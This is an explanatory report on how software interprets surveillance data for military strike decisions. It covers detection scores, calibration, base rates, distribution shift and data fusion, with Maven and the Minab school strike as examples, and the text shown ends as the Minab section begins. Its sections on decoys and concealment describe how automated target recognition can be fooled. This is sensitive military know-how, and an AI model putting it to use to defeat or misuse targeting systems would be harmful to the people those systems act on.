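# Can Computers Interpret Surveillance Data Well Enough for Decisions to Kill?

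## How surveillance data becomes a decision to strike

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary and an area. Armed forces do it with drones, satellites, radar, radio intercepts and reports from people on the ground, and one use is finding targets. Computers have long helped carry and store this material, and now they also do much of the interpreting. Software finds vehicles in video, links a radio signal to a building, summarises reports and proposes targets. Many officers, engineers and lawyers argue that computers must not make the decision to kill, because they can only process information, while a person can apply knowledge to it and judge the effects of an attack. Whether they are right may depend on which step of the process is being considered.

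The law of armed conflict puts three duties on anyone who plans an attack. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, describes precautions as the duty that gives effect to the other two. For example, an attacker has to check whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry in order to comply with distinction.

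### One launcher, from sensor to damage assessment

Suppose a country at war suspects its enemy is hiding a mobile missile launcher in farmland near a town. Procedures differ between armed forces, but the work would run roughly as follows.

Intelligence staff first task the sensors by deciding which area to watch, what kind of object to look for, and how soon they need an answer. Software can work out when a satellite will pass overhead and can fly a drone along its route, but a person makes these initial decisions. *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence paper meant to provoke debate about drones, describes such a mission, in which an aircraft monitors an area for one type of target and reports its contacts to a supervisor.

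The drone sends back high-definition video, which needs about 6 megabits a second by the ministry's figures, or about 65 gigabytes for each full day that one aircraft watches. Detection software goes through the frames, draws a box around each object that resembles something in its training examples, and attaches a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.87". An analyst then looks at the flagged frames. The analyst can take 0.87 to mean that 87 in 100 such boxes contain launchers only if someone has checked that the software's scores match the facts in similar conditions. This match is called calibration.

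A box drawn around an object in an image is not enough to identify it. A long vehicle with a tube on its back may be a missile launcher, a crane, a fuel tanker or a decoy. Software can retrieve other records of the same place, such as older satellite images, intercepted radio traffic or an informant's report from last week, and combine them into one estimate, a process called data fusion. The analyst considers what else could explain the evidence, and whether the vehicle's movements over time (its pattern of life) fit a missile crew or a farm.

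If the analyst's superiors accept the identification, their staff open a target file and put the launcher on a list. The file gives the launcher's location and function, the evidence, and the reason for striking. Software can fill in most of those fields, rank the launcher against other candidates and suggest a weapon. The value of destroying the launcher depends on the campaign's priorities, which commanders set.

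Legal and collateral review comes next. A program can model the chosen weapon's blast and estimate, from building and population records, how many people are likely to be within its reach. A legal adviser considers whether the evidence supports calling the object military and whether the expected harm could be excessive. *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2018) describes what British commanders and their legal advisers may expect of each other. After hearing the advice, the commander approves or refuses the strike. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 paper, legal responsibility stays with the last person to issue the command authorising the action.

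After approval, a crew releases the weapon, whose computer guides it to the aim point. The crew has one more chance to notice that the vehicle has moved or that a bus has stopped beside it. The ministry considered this an advantage of the Reaper, an armed drone that can stay overhead while its crew checks repeatedly, with legal advisers if necessary.

After the strike, sensors observe the site again to assess the damage. Software compares pictures from before and after, and an analyst decides whether the launcher is out of action, whether the strike hurt anyone else, and whether to attack again. This is a weaker check on the earlier steps than it seems, because an analyst who asks only whether the weapon hit its aim point will record a success even if the target was a fuel tanker mistaken for a launcher.

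Uncertainty tends to be left out as information is passed on. The 0.87 on the video frame becomes the word "launcher" in the target file, and the lawyer and the commander work from the file. Suppose the identification, the estimate of who is nearby, and the claim that the target is still at its recorded position are each right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of cases, though nobody in the chain has seen a figure below 90 per cent.

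### Data, information, knowledge and judgement

People who argue about what the computer contributes to a decision to strike use the words data, information, knowledge and judgement in different ways.

Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022) distinguish data, information and knowledge in *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict*. Data are raw, unconnected observations, such as temperature readings, and a simple thermostat can act on a single reading alone. Information is data that somebody has sorted and put in context for a purpose, such as readings from several rooms set beside the hours when people are at home and the price of electricity. Knowledge means making sense of information while being aware of the limits of the data and of the model that sorted them, and it draws on experience and prediction. In the case of the launcher, the pixels are data, and "long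 vehicle, this grid reference, 06:40" is information. Knowledge lets an analyst add that farmers in this district move irrigation pipe on trailers of the same length at this time of year.

That account does not limit knowledge to human beings. Voeneky and colleagues observe that the field of artificial intelligence rests on the presumption that a computer can reproduce the steps from data to knowledge and on to purposeful action.

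Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, which is a stricter standard than being right. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies epistemology, the study of knowledge, to weapons design, and counts competence, context and luck as important alongside accuracy. A classifier can be right by luck. If every launcher in its training pictures stood on concrete, it may label launchers correctly by responding to the concrete, and it will then miss a launcher parked on grass.

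Engineers use "knowledge" and "judgement" in a less demanding sense. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), by the British defence engineer Tony Gillespie, uses a design for unmanned vehicles called 4D/RCS. Each unit in the design, human or machine, has a "knowledge database", a shared store of information, and a "value judgement" function, which ranks options against set criteria. A machine of this kind has knowledge and makes judgements by definition, whether or not its database contains any information about irrigation pipe.

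Framing the question in terms of tasks is therefore safer. Applying knowledge means using facts and experience from outside the data to decide what the data mean. Judging consequences means predicting what an action is likely to cause and deciding whether those effects are acceptable. Later events can prove the prediction wrong, but they cannot disprove the judgment of acceptability in the same way.

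Defence-in-Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019) recounts an incident from the Falklands War that shows why the first of these tasks matters. In 1982 an aircraft approached the British fleet on an intercept course with an apparently hostile profile. The rules of engagement and the law permitted Admiral Woodward to shoot it down, but he held fire. It was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. Meeting the formal conditions for an attack had not established what the aircraft was. This one case doesn't show how often commanders judge correctly, however, and a computer loaded with the airline timetables might also have identified the airliner.

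### Where the claim comes from

The claim being tested is that computers can process information, but people must apply knowledge and judge consequences. Gillespie and Robin West, both then at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, treated this as an engineering problem. They started from the legal principles of necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and asked which people in a drone's chain of command a machine could replace without breaking the law. According to Drone Wars UK's *Drone Laws* (2011), they concluded that humans are suited to subjective, qualitative decisions and machines to quantitative ones, so the next step was to turn the qualitative criteria into quantitative ones. They acknowledged that a fully autonomous armed system might never be acceptable.

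The claim was originally closer to a design requirement than a prohibition, and meeting it depends on whether the questions behind a strike can be converted into quantities a computer can use. "Is this a launcher?" converts fairly well into a probability and a threshold for acting on it. Judging whether harm is excessive, however, requires a rate of exchange between civilian lives and military advantage, which no sensor measures.

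In its 2011 paper, which cited Gillespie and West, the UK Ministry of Defence made a technical argument and a legal one. It argued that distinction and proportionality would probably involve "elements of ambiguity requiring sophisticated judgement", which machines handle badly, so a solution would likely need some form of artificial intelligence. Most estimates put the arrival of that technology between five and fifteen years away. Until then, people would have to intervene at key stages of most armed missions, though the ministry thought some autonomy was already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. It saw no legal bar in principle to letting a controlling system fire based on its own sensors, which "would be entirely legal" if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly and satisfy the rules of engagement.

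The ministry's other argument was moral. It wrote that a robot sees no difference between a tank and a school bus, both being "merely algorithms in a programme", and that a robot cannot imagine the repercussions of its actions and therefore cannot take responsibility for them. Classifiers are built to label tanks and buses differently, so the remark is wrong about recognition, but the ministry meant that neither label includes any idea of children on board. A current language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can readily list the consequences of hitting a school bus, so the remark no longer describes what machines can produce. An agent must be able to foresee consequences to be responsible for them, but it does not follow that every agent with this ability is responsible. Better machines could therefore remove the objection about foresight without removing the one about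 responsibility.

The ministry also gave the opposing argument that a robot cannot hate, and that anger cannot drive it to a massacre like the one American soldiers committed at My Lai in 1968.

Gillespie (2015), in *New Technologies and Design for the Laws of Armed Conflict*, holds that a properly planned procurement process can produce military systems that comply fully with humanitarian law. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* describes a mechanism. Each unit interprets its sensor data, updates a model of the world, uses the model to predict the results of its possible actions, and ranks the options. Before acting, it checks the chosen option against its "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking a superior. If the option falls outside that range, it tries another, and if none is allowed, it enters a fail-safe mode and informs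 the unit above. If an action's effect is in doubt or would exceed a set limit, the system first refers the action and its justification to the human leader. Gillespie applies the scheme to software that identifies targets for a pilot about to release a weapon.

Here the machine does much of what the claim assigns to people, since it stores knowledge and predicts consequences. A person handles the cases it refers. The weak point is that the system refers a case only when its confidence is low, so it won't refer one where it is wrong about the launcher but its confidence is high. Hard limits on what the system may do would still apply, but they would only limit the harm from the mistake, not detect it.

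Others have since made the same claim with varying firmness. A commission on drones concluded in 2014 that nobody could use the machine learning of the time to programme lethal autonomous weapons that complied with the Geneva conventions in ground operations. Its chair, writing in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, now accepts that AI can do the analytic part of a decision to use lethal force, and asks whether it can also apply moral constraints. Legal and software experts were firmer, telling a House of Lords committee in 2023 that AI cannot parse the complex context of combat and probably never will, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. The ministry's fifteen years ran out in March 2026. It has withdrawn both the 2011 paper and its successor, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, so neither is current doctrine, but people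 still make the argument in them.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The launcher example assumed a decision support system, which is software that analyses information and offers findings or recommendations to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large sets of examples. The British army's ASGARD network is a current example. In *Drone footage shows 'manifestly unlawful' US strike on civilians*, Drone Wars UK quotes a reporter who attended a briefing on the network and described "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools".

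Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, adds that people set its target profiles and limits beforehand. Some of these weapons have been in service for years, such as the Phalanx and C-RAM guns, which automatically shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The UK Ministry of Defence defended this automation in 2011, arguing that no human could respond in time.

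The ministry called those guns "automated" because it reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent as a person does. By that standard, no drone in service or in development was autonomous. The ministry defined an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. A trained image classifier fits neither description, because nobody wrote its rules, its output on a new picture is hard to predict, and it cannot understand a commander's intent. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the Lords committee later urged the government to adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons.

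Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, and this is true of many criticisms. For instance, the complaint that no human chose the target applies to autonomous weapons but not to decision support systems. Faulty interpretation, however, is a problem for both, because the same classifier, with the same weakness involving concrete, can feed a weapon's guidance or an analyst's screen. In the weapon, the error leads directly to an attack within the area and period the operators have allowed. An analyst may catch the error on the screen, but only with information besides the software's output. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the standing concerns about decision support.

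According to the ministry, an attack that a human authorises is lawful if that person believed, on the information available, that it met the legal requirements. A commander can therefore meet this test in good faith while relying on a file that is wrong or out of date. One question about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was whether the file on the building was still accurate.

### The Maven Smart System

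The largest example of decision support is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which is the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and preparing targets. Maven combines data streams and intelligence from many separate systems into one picture for commanders and helps them move faster from a possible target to a strike, as Harper (2026) describes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. This saves analysts from copying data between screens, but it may also give them fewer chances to notice when other data contradicts a wrong entry.

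Another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, gives an idea of how such platforms work. According to the company's marketing, as described by Wood and colleagues, it gathers feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Vision models detect and track vehicles and buildings in the images, while language models search the text for people, places and signs of intent. Users can set rules that trigger alerts or type questions in plain English.

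James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 since the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The ceiling on Maven's contract passed $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

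Many teams work at once, and planners can prepare files on fixed sites such as airfields long before a war, so individual decisions may have taken longer than four minutes. The 13,000 is the number of targets struck. To learn how many were correctly identified, someone would have to establish what had been at each place.

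## Recognising objects in images and signals

The boxes, labels and scores in the launcher example come from object detection, which is usually the first step in identifying a target. The Maven Smart System shows the results as yellow boxes over satellite pictures or drone video, and analysts confirm or reject the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. How much an analyst can infer from a box depends on how the software produced it and how rare the target is.

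### From pixels to a box, a label and a score

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each pixel. The detector is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, people collect thousands of images, draw a box around every vehicle and label its type. The network produces its own boxes and labels for each image. A program then measures how far these are from the human ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the early calculations respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels or the outline of a cab.

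Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, describe two common families of detector. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") predicts boxes and class scores in a single pass over the whole picture, which is fast enough for live video. Most versions produce several overlapping boxes for one vehicle, so a further step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others. DETR predicts the full set of objects at once and doesn't need this step. It also makes more use of an object's surroundings. For each box, both families output four numbers that set its position and size, and a score for each type of object in the training labels. The operator sets a threshold, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it.

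The same networks can work on radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and receives the echoes from different angles as the aircraft or satellite carrying it moves. Signal processing and geometry turn the echoes into an image, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains. Each pixel holds the strength and timing of an echo, and discarding the timing leaves a greyscale picture. SAR works at night and through cloud, when an ordinary camera is of little use.

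The last step is to calculate the score beside each box. Suppose the network's raw outputs for one box are 3 for launcher, 1 for lorry and −1 for crane. A common formula, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each output, giving 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, and divides each result by their total, 23.2. The scores are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

These scores each lie between 0 and 1 and, apart from rounding, add up to 1, as probabilities do. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that the formula doesn't guarantee that they match the facts. If training had doubled every raw output, to 6, 2 and −2, the network would still choose the same label for every object, but the launcher's score would be 0.98. The formula also divides the whole total among the listed labels, so a combine harvester will get a score as a launcher, a lorry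 and a crane unless the designers have added a "none of these" option and trained it well.

### Rare targets and false alarms

An alarm on a real launcher is a true positive, and an alarm on anything else is a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of real launchers that set off an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that set one off. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which is what an analyst looking at an alarm needs to know.

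Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. Its sensitivity is 95 per cent and its false-positive rate is 1 per cent. It finds 95 of the launchers and misses five. It also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the other 999,900 objects, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, so precision is 0.94 per cent. The detector has nevertheless classified 99 per cent of all the objects correctly, and a salesman could truthfully say so. (A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.)

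The cause is the base rate, the share of objects that are launchers. Before an alarm, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 95 times as likely for a launcher as for another object (0.95 divided by 0.01), so it raises the odds by a factor of 95, to only about 1 to 105.

A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds that a flagged object is a launcher by 95 again, provided its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. It passes about 90 of the 95 launchers and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, which raises precision to 47 per cent. A third such check would raise it to nearly 99 per cent, but the three together would miss about 14 of the original 100 launchers.

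Independent checks are hard to get, however. A second network trained on similar pictures, or a tired analyst looking at the same blurred frame, may well mistake the same crane for a launcher. If the second check passes half of the first detector's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 5,000 remain alongside the 90 launchers, and precision is still below 2 per cent. A radio intercept or a picture from another angle may therefore help more than a better network applied to the same image.

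A second stage reduced false alarms in a search of real images for Vietnam War bomb craters. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Study Uses AI to Estimate Unexploded Bombs from Vietnam War*, a researcher counted 177 craters in the images by eye. The software's first stage found 157 of them and raised 1,142 false alarms, a precision of 12 per cent. The second stage removed 96 per cent of the false alarms and lost only five real craters, which raised precision to about 77 per cent. Craters are easier to find than launchers because they don't move and nobody disguises them.

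Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it was producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections for analysts to reject.

### When scores stop matching the facts

Engineers test a detector's calibration by grouping boxes with similar scores and measuring what share of each group is correct. If that share is lower than the scores, the detector is overconfident. Engineers can correct the scores with a formula fitted to the test results, but the correction holds only in conditions like those of the test.

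The base rate, for example, can change. Suppose the engineers calibrated the launcher detector on pictures in which half the objects were launchers, so that a score of 0.87 meant an 87 per cent chance of a launcher. That score raises the odds from even to 87 to 13, a factor of about 6.7. In farmland where one object in 10,000 is a launcher, the same score on an otherwise identical picture means a chance of about 1 in 1,500.

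The appearance of things can also change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, reports that calibration often fails in such conditions, in ways that can vary by object type, size and region. A detector may give high scores to wrong boxes and low scores to correct ones. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested a simple task, reading digits, and found that calibration error on one measure was eight times as high on digits from a new collection as on digits like those used in training.

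Correcting a detector's confidence scores doesn't fix its detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two studies of road scenes and concludes that unfamiliar conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects. In simulated fog, recalibration made the scores match the facts more closely, but the detectors still placed their boxes less accurately than in clear air. Missed objects are harder for an analyst to notice than wrong detections, because there is no box to check.

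### Snow, new scenes and unfamiliar vehicles

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. In aerial pictures, it can come from changes in the weather, the road layout, the types of vehicle, or the camera's resolution and angle (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*). Snow can be especially damaging. One detector in *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) scored 43.1 on clear street scenes, 37.1 when a program added fog to them, and 5.6 when it added snow.

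Some of the clearest recent measurements come from radar. For more than 25 years researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten kinds of military vehicle, and networks now score about 99 per cent on it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a network trained on the same images with the middle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. It named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. The ground around each type of vehicle was distinctive enough to identify it, much like the concrete under the launchers in the earlier example. A network shown only the vehicles scored 98.5 per cent, so the task can be done without the background, but the ordinary test score doesn't show which clues a network has used.

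*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder set, with 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, bare soil and sandstone. It identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in new images of the same places, but 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 per cent.

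Accuracy also depended on how steeply the radar pointed down, which Shaya varied. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Taking the same number of training images from more angles did not help.

Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to a military problem, since an army is likely to have plenty of pictures of familiar vehicles and few of its enemy's newest ones. Shaya trained the network on images of most vehicles at the test angle, but showed it a few only from an angle 45 degrees away. The better data on most vehicles made those few harder to recognise. The network identified them 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had been trained on no vehicles at the test angle. In most of its errors, it gave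 the name of a vehicle it had learned at that angle.

Partial views and odd positions cause similar errors. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), a former F/A-18 pilot showed how a neural network of that period misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they were tipped over or turned to unusual angles, and noted that such positions are normal on a battlefield.

Smaller objects are also harder to recognise. A launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only 24 by 6 pixels in an image with half-metre pixels. A surface-to-air missile site is much larger, and its pattern of launch pads is distinctive from above. The science journalist Jeremy Hsu reported that a network performed impressively at finding such sites in satellite images. Davis, one of the researchers, warned that mobile launchers and radars would be much harder to find because they cover fewer pixels.

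Liezenga and colleagues tested this kind of difficulty on military footage in a study presented in May 2026. They ran eight families of ready-made detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 video frames of people, tanks, armoured vehicles and cars. The aerial footage came from a French military site with some rain, and the ground footage came from snowy Norway. Trees hid some of the objects. The detectors only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle", and a detector's box counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

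The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 out of 100. This score combines precision and sensitivity over all thresholds, and is not the percentage of boxes that were right. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. The scoring was sometimes harsh, penalising boxes that found a tank but left out the gun barrel. Extra training on civilian drone pictures, still without any military images, raised one detector's aerial score from 17.5 to 27.1. The study therefore measures how well free software works when an army adds no data of its own. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

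General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text have not yet coped better with unfamiliar objects in overhead imagery, even though they need no list of labels. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 of them on satellite and aerial pictures and found persistent weaknesses in fine detail and robustness. In *RSVideo* (August 2026), the best model correctly answered 40 per cent of five-choice questions about overhead video, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The questions tested reasoning about change over time more than scene recognition, and these models are improving fast.

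### Decoys and deception

An enemy can deliberately cause errors with a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, that gives off the same evidence as a real one. Cranes and tankers resemble launchers by accident and will fail most second checks, but the builder of a decoy can design it to pass both the first check and the second.

Suppose the enemy places 400 decoys among the million objects, and each is as likely as a real launcher to pass either of the two independent checks. Analysts end up with about 90 launchers, 100 accidental false alarms and 361 decoys. Precision falls from 47 per cent to 16 per cent. More training pictures will not help if the decoys look identical to launchers in pictures. A sensor might help if it measures something the decoys' builder didn't copy, such as engine heat or radio traffic.

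Concealment aims instead to make the detector miss a real launcher. Smoke and netting can defeat a camera, though radar can penetrate smoke. An enemy can also exploit weaknesses in the network itself. The former pilot pointed out in 2019 that researchers had already fooled software that read street signs and recognised faces, and expected the same weaknesses to matter in weapons. Shaya's results suggest that if a network relies on the ground around a vehicle, moving the vehicle to different ground may be enough to make the network miss it.

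### Machines compared with analysts

The published figures for Maven's accuracy are mostly old, and they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in December 2017, a week into its first combat trial, the software was identifying people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. In Somalia, where Maven arrived the same month, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which cites Manson's book. The two figures could both be true of the same software, because a detector can find 80 per cent of the people in a video and still raise more false alarms than true ones.

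Later figures varied widely with the setting. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. The Americans collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the software, sometimes overnight, and the scores began to recover. Engineers can therefore overcome distribution shift, but only after they have pictures of the new conditions, which they are least likely to have in the opening days of a war.

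These figures are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Maven's developers struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because nobody had measured how well people did. In a comparison published in 2024, analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps scored 84 per cent and Maven about 60 per cent. People make grave mistakes too. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort, American fighter pilots misidentified two American helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down. The former pilot cited that operation as evidence of human error, and argued that armed forces would be obliged to use machines if they ever proved better than people at identifying targets.

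Machines are already far ahead of human analysts in speed and coverage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Greater coverage can outweigh lower accuracy. If 100 launchers were spread evenly over a region, analysts who spot 84 per cent of the launchers in the images they view, but have time for only 2 per cent of the images, would find one or two. Software that spots 60 per cent and covers every image would find 60, along with a great many false alarms that somebody would have to check.

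Software sometimes detects people and objects that human analysts miss in the same footage. As American forces prepared a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When Maven's team later ran the software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often the software missed people. They do show that a detector can protect civilians as well as find targets, if its users set it to look for them. But detection alone isn't enough to protect civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven found a vehicle in Syria in 2019 that people had missed, but a box around a vehicle doesn't show whether it is hostile.

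An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit each day from under 100 to 1,000 (*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson, 2026). That figure, like the count of targets struck in Iran, measures output, not accuracy. Manson still calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool". Recognition on board the weapon has lagged. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition on the drones being developed for the Pacific has not been successful, although the algorithms have sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

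## Combining sources and keeping records current

An alarm from a detector is weak evidence when launchers are rare, so analysts look for other sources on the same object. Much of the Maven Smart System's work is combining such sources into one estimate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that American officials said they relied on to identify the most important targets in Iran. A combined estimate can be far more accurate than any one source, but it can also be wrong with high confidence if the sources were copied from one another or are years out of date.

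### Bayes' rule and repeated reports

The sum that raised the odds after a launcher alarm was an example of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should change a belief. The factor by which the odds rise or fall is called the likelihood ratio. It is the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

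Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a barn hides a missile launcher, which is odds of 1 to 9. An informant then reports a launcher in the barn. Past checks suggest that this informant reports a launcher at 90 per cent of the barns that hold one and at 10 per cent of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance. If a second, equally reliable informant independently reports the same thing, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The reports are independent if a mistake by the first informant doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely.

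Now suppose the second informant never saw the barn and only repeated what the first had told him. He would have reported a launcher whether or not there was one, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

Often the analyst can't tell which of these happened. If there is an even chance that the second informant was copying, he would back up the first report 95 per cent of the time when the barn holds a launcher (the average of 100 and 90) and 55 per cent of the time when it doesn't (the average of 100 and 10). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7, and the chance that the barn holds a launcher rises only to 63 per cent, so the possibility of copying removes most of the second report's value.

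Copies accumulate easily in intelligence work because a summary may quote a report, a database entry may quote the summary, and a target file may quote the entry. A program that counted those four documents as independent would raise its estimate from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent (odds of 729 to 1), even though only one person had looked at the barn. To avoid this, the program needs a record of where each item came from, so that it can count items with the same origin only once.

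### Missing evidence

A lack of reports is evidence of absence only if somebody was able to look. After the first informant's report, the chance that the barn holds a launcher is 50 per cent. A drone then watches the barn for a week, looking for the tracks of a heavy vehicle. Such a watch would find tracks at 80 per cent of barns with a launcher and 10 per cent of barns without one. If the drone finds none, the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 90, or 0.22, and the chance of a launcher falls to 18 per cent. If cloud hid the barn all week, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50 per cent. A database may hold the same empty field in both cases, and software that reads the field as "no tracks" will lower its estimate even when cloud hid the barn.

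The same mistake makes an attack more likely when the question is whether civilians use a building. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. If the list holds 90 per cent of the schools in an area, a building's absence from it cuts the odds that the building is a school by about 90 per cent. If the list holds only 30 per cent, absence cuts the odds by about 30 per cent. Wes Bryant, who worked from 2024 in the Pentagon office that updated the lists, told the Associated Press that people there knew the lists were out of date. He said that cuts to the office under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped the updating, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

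Gaps of this kind are unlikely to be random, because intelligence staff direct sensors at suspected military sites and search the results for military activity. Their files may therefore contain detailed information about a base and nothing about the children who walk past it every morning.

### How records go out of date

A record that was correct when it was written becomes less reliable with time. Suppose that 3 per cent of the sites in a target database change their use each year and nobody updates the entries. After one year, 97 per cent of the entries would still be correct. After ten years, about 74 per cent would be (0.97 to the tenth power), so about 260 of every 1,000 records would be wrong.

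The 3 per cent is an assumption made for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent a year, about 100 of the 1,000 records would be wrong, and at 5 per cent, about 400. The calculation also assumes that every site is equally likely to change and that none changes back. Many of the 260 errors would not affect a site's legal status, for instance if a barracks had become an ammunition store. But if one in 20 of the changed sites had become a school or a clinic, the list would contain 13 such sites.

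American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes older than this, at 10 or 20 years, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. At the assumed rate, 46 per cent of 20-year-old records would be wrong. Checking every record against a new image every two years would keep the share of wrong records below 6 per cent.

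Combining sources can hide the age of the evidence. If an officer creates a target file today from a seven-year-old picture, the file carries today's date, and so does a new ranking of old files. If the software stores only the date of the latest edit, it can't give less weight to a file based on an old picture.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base.

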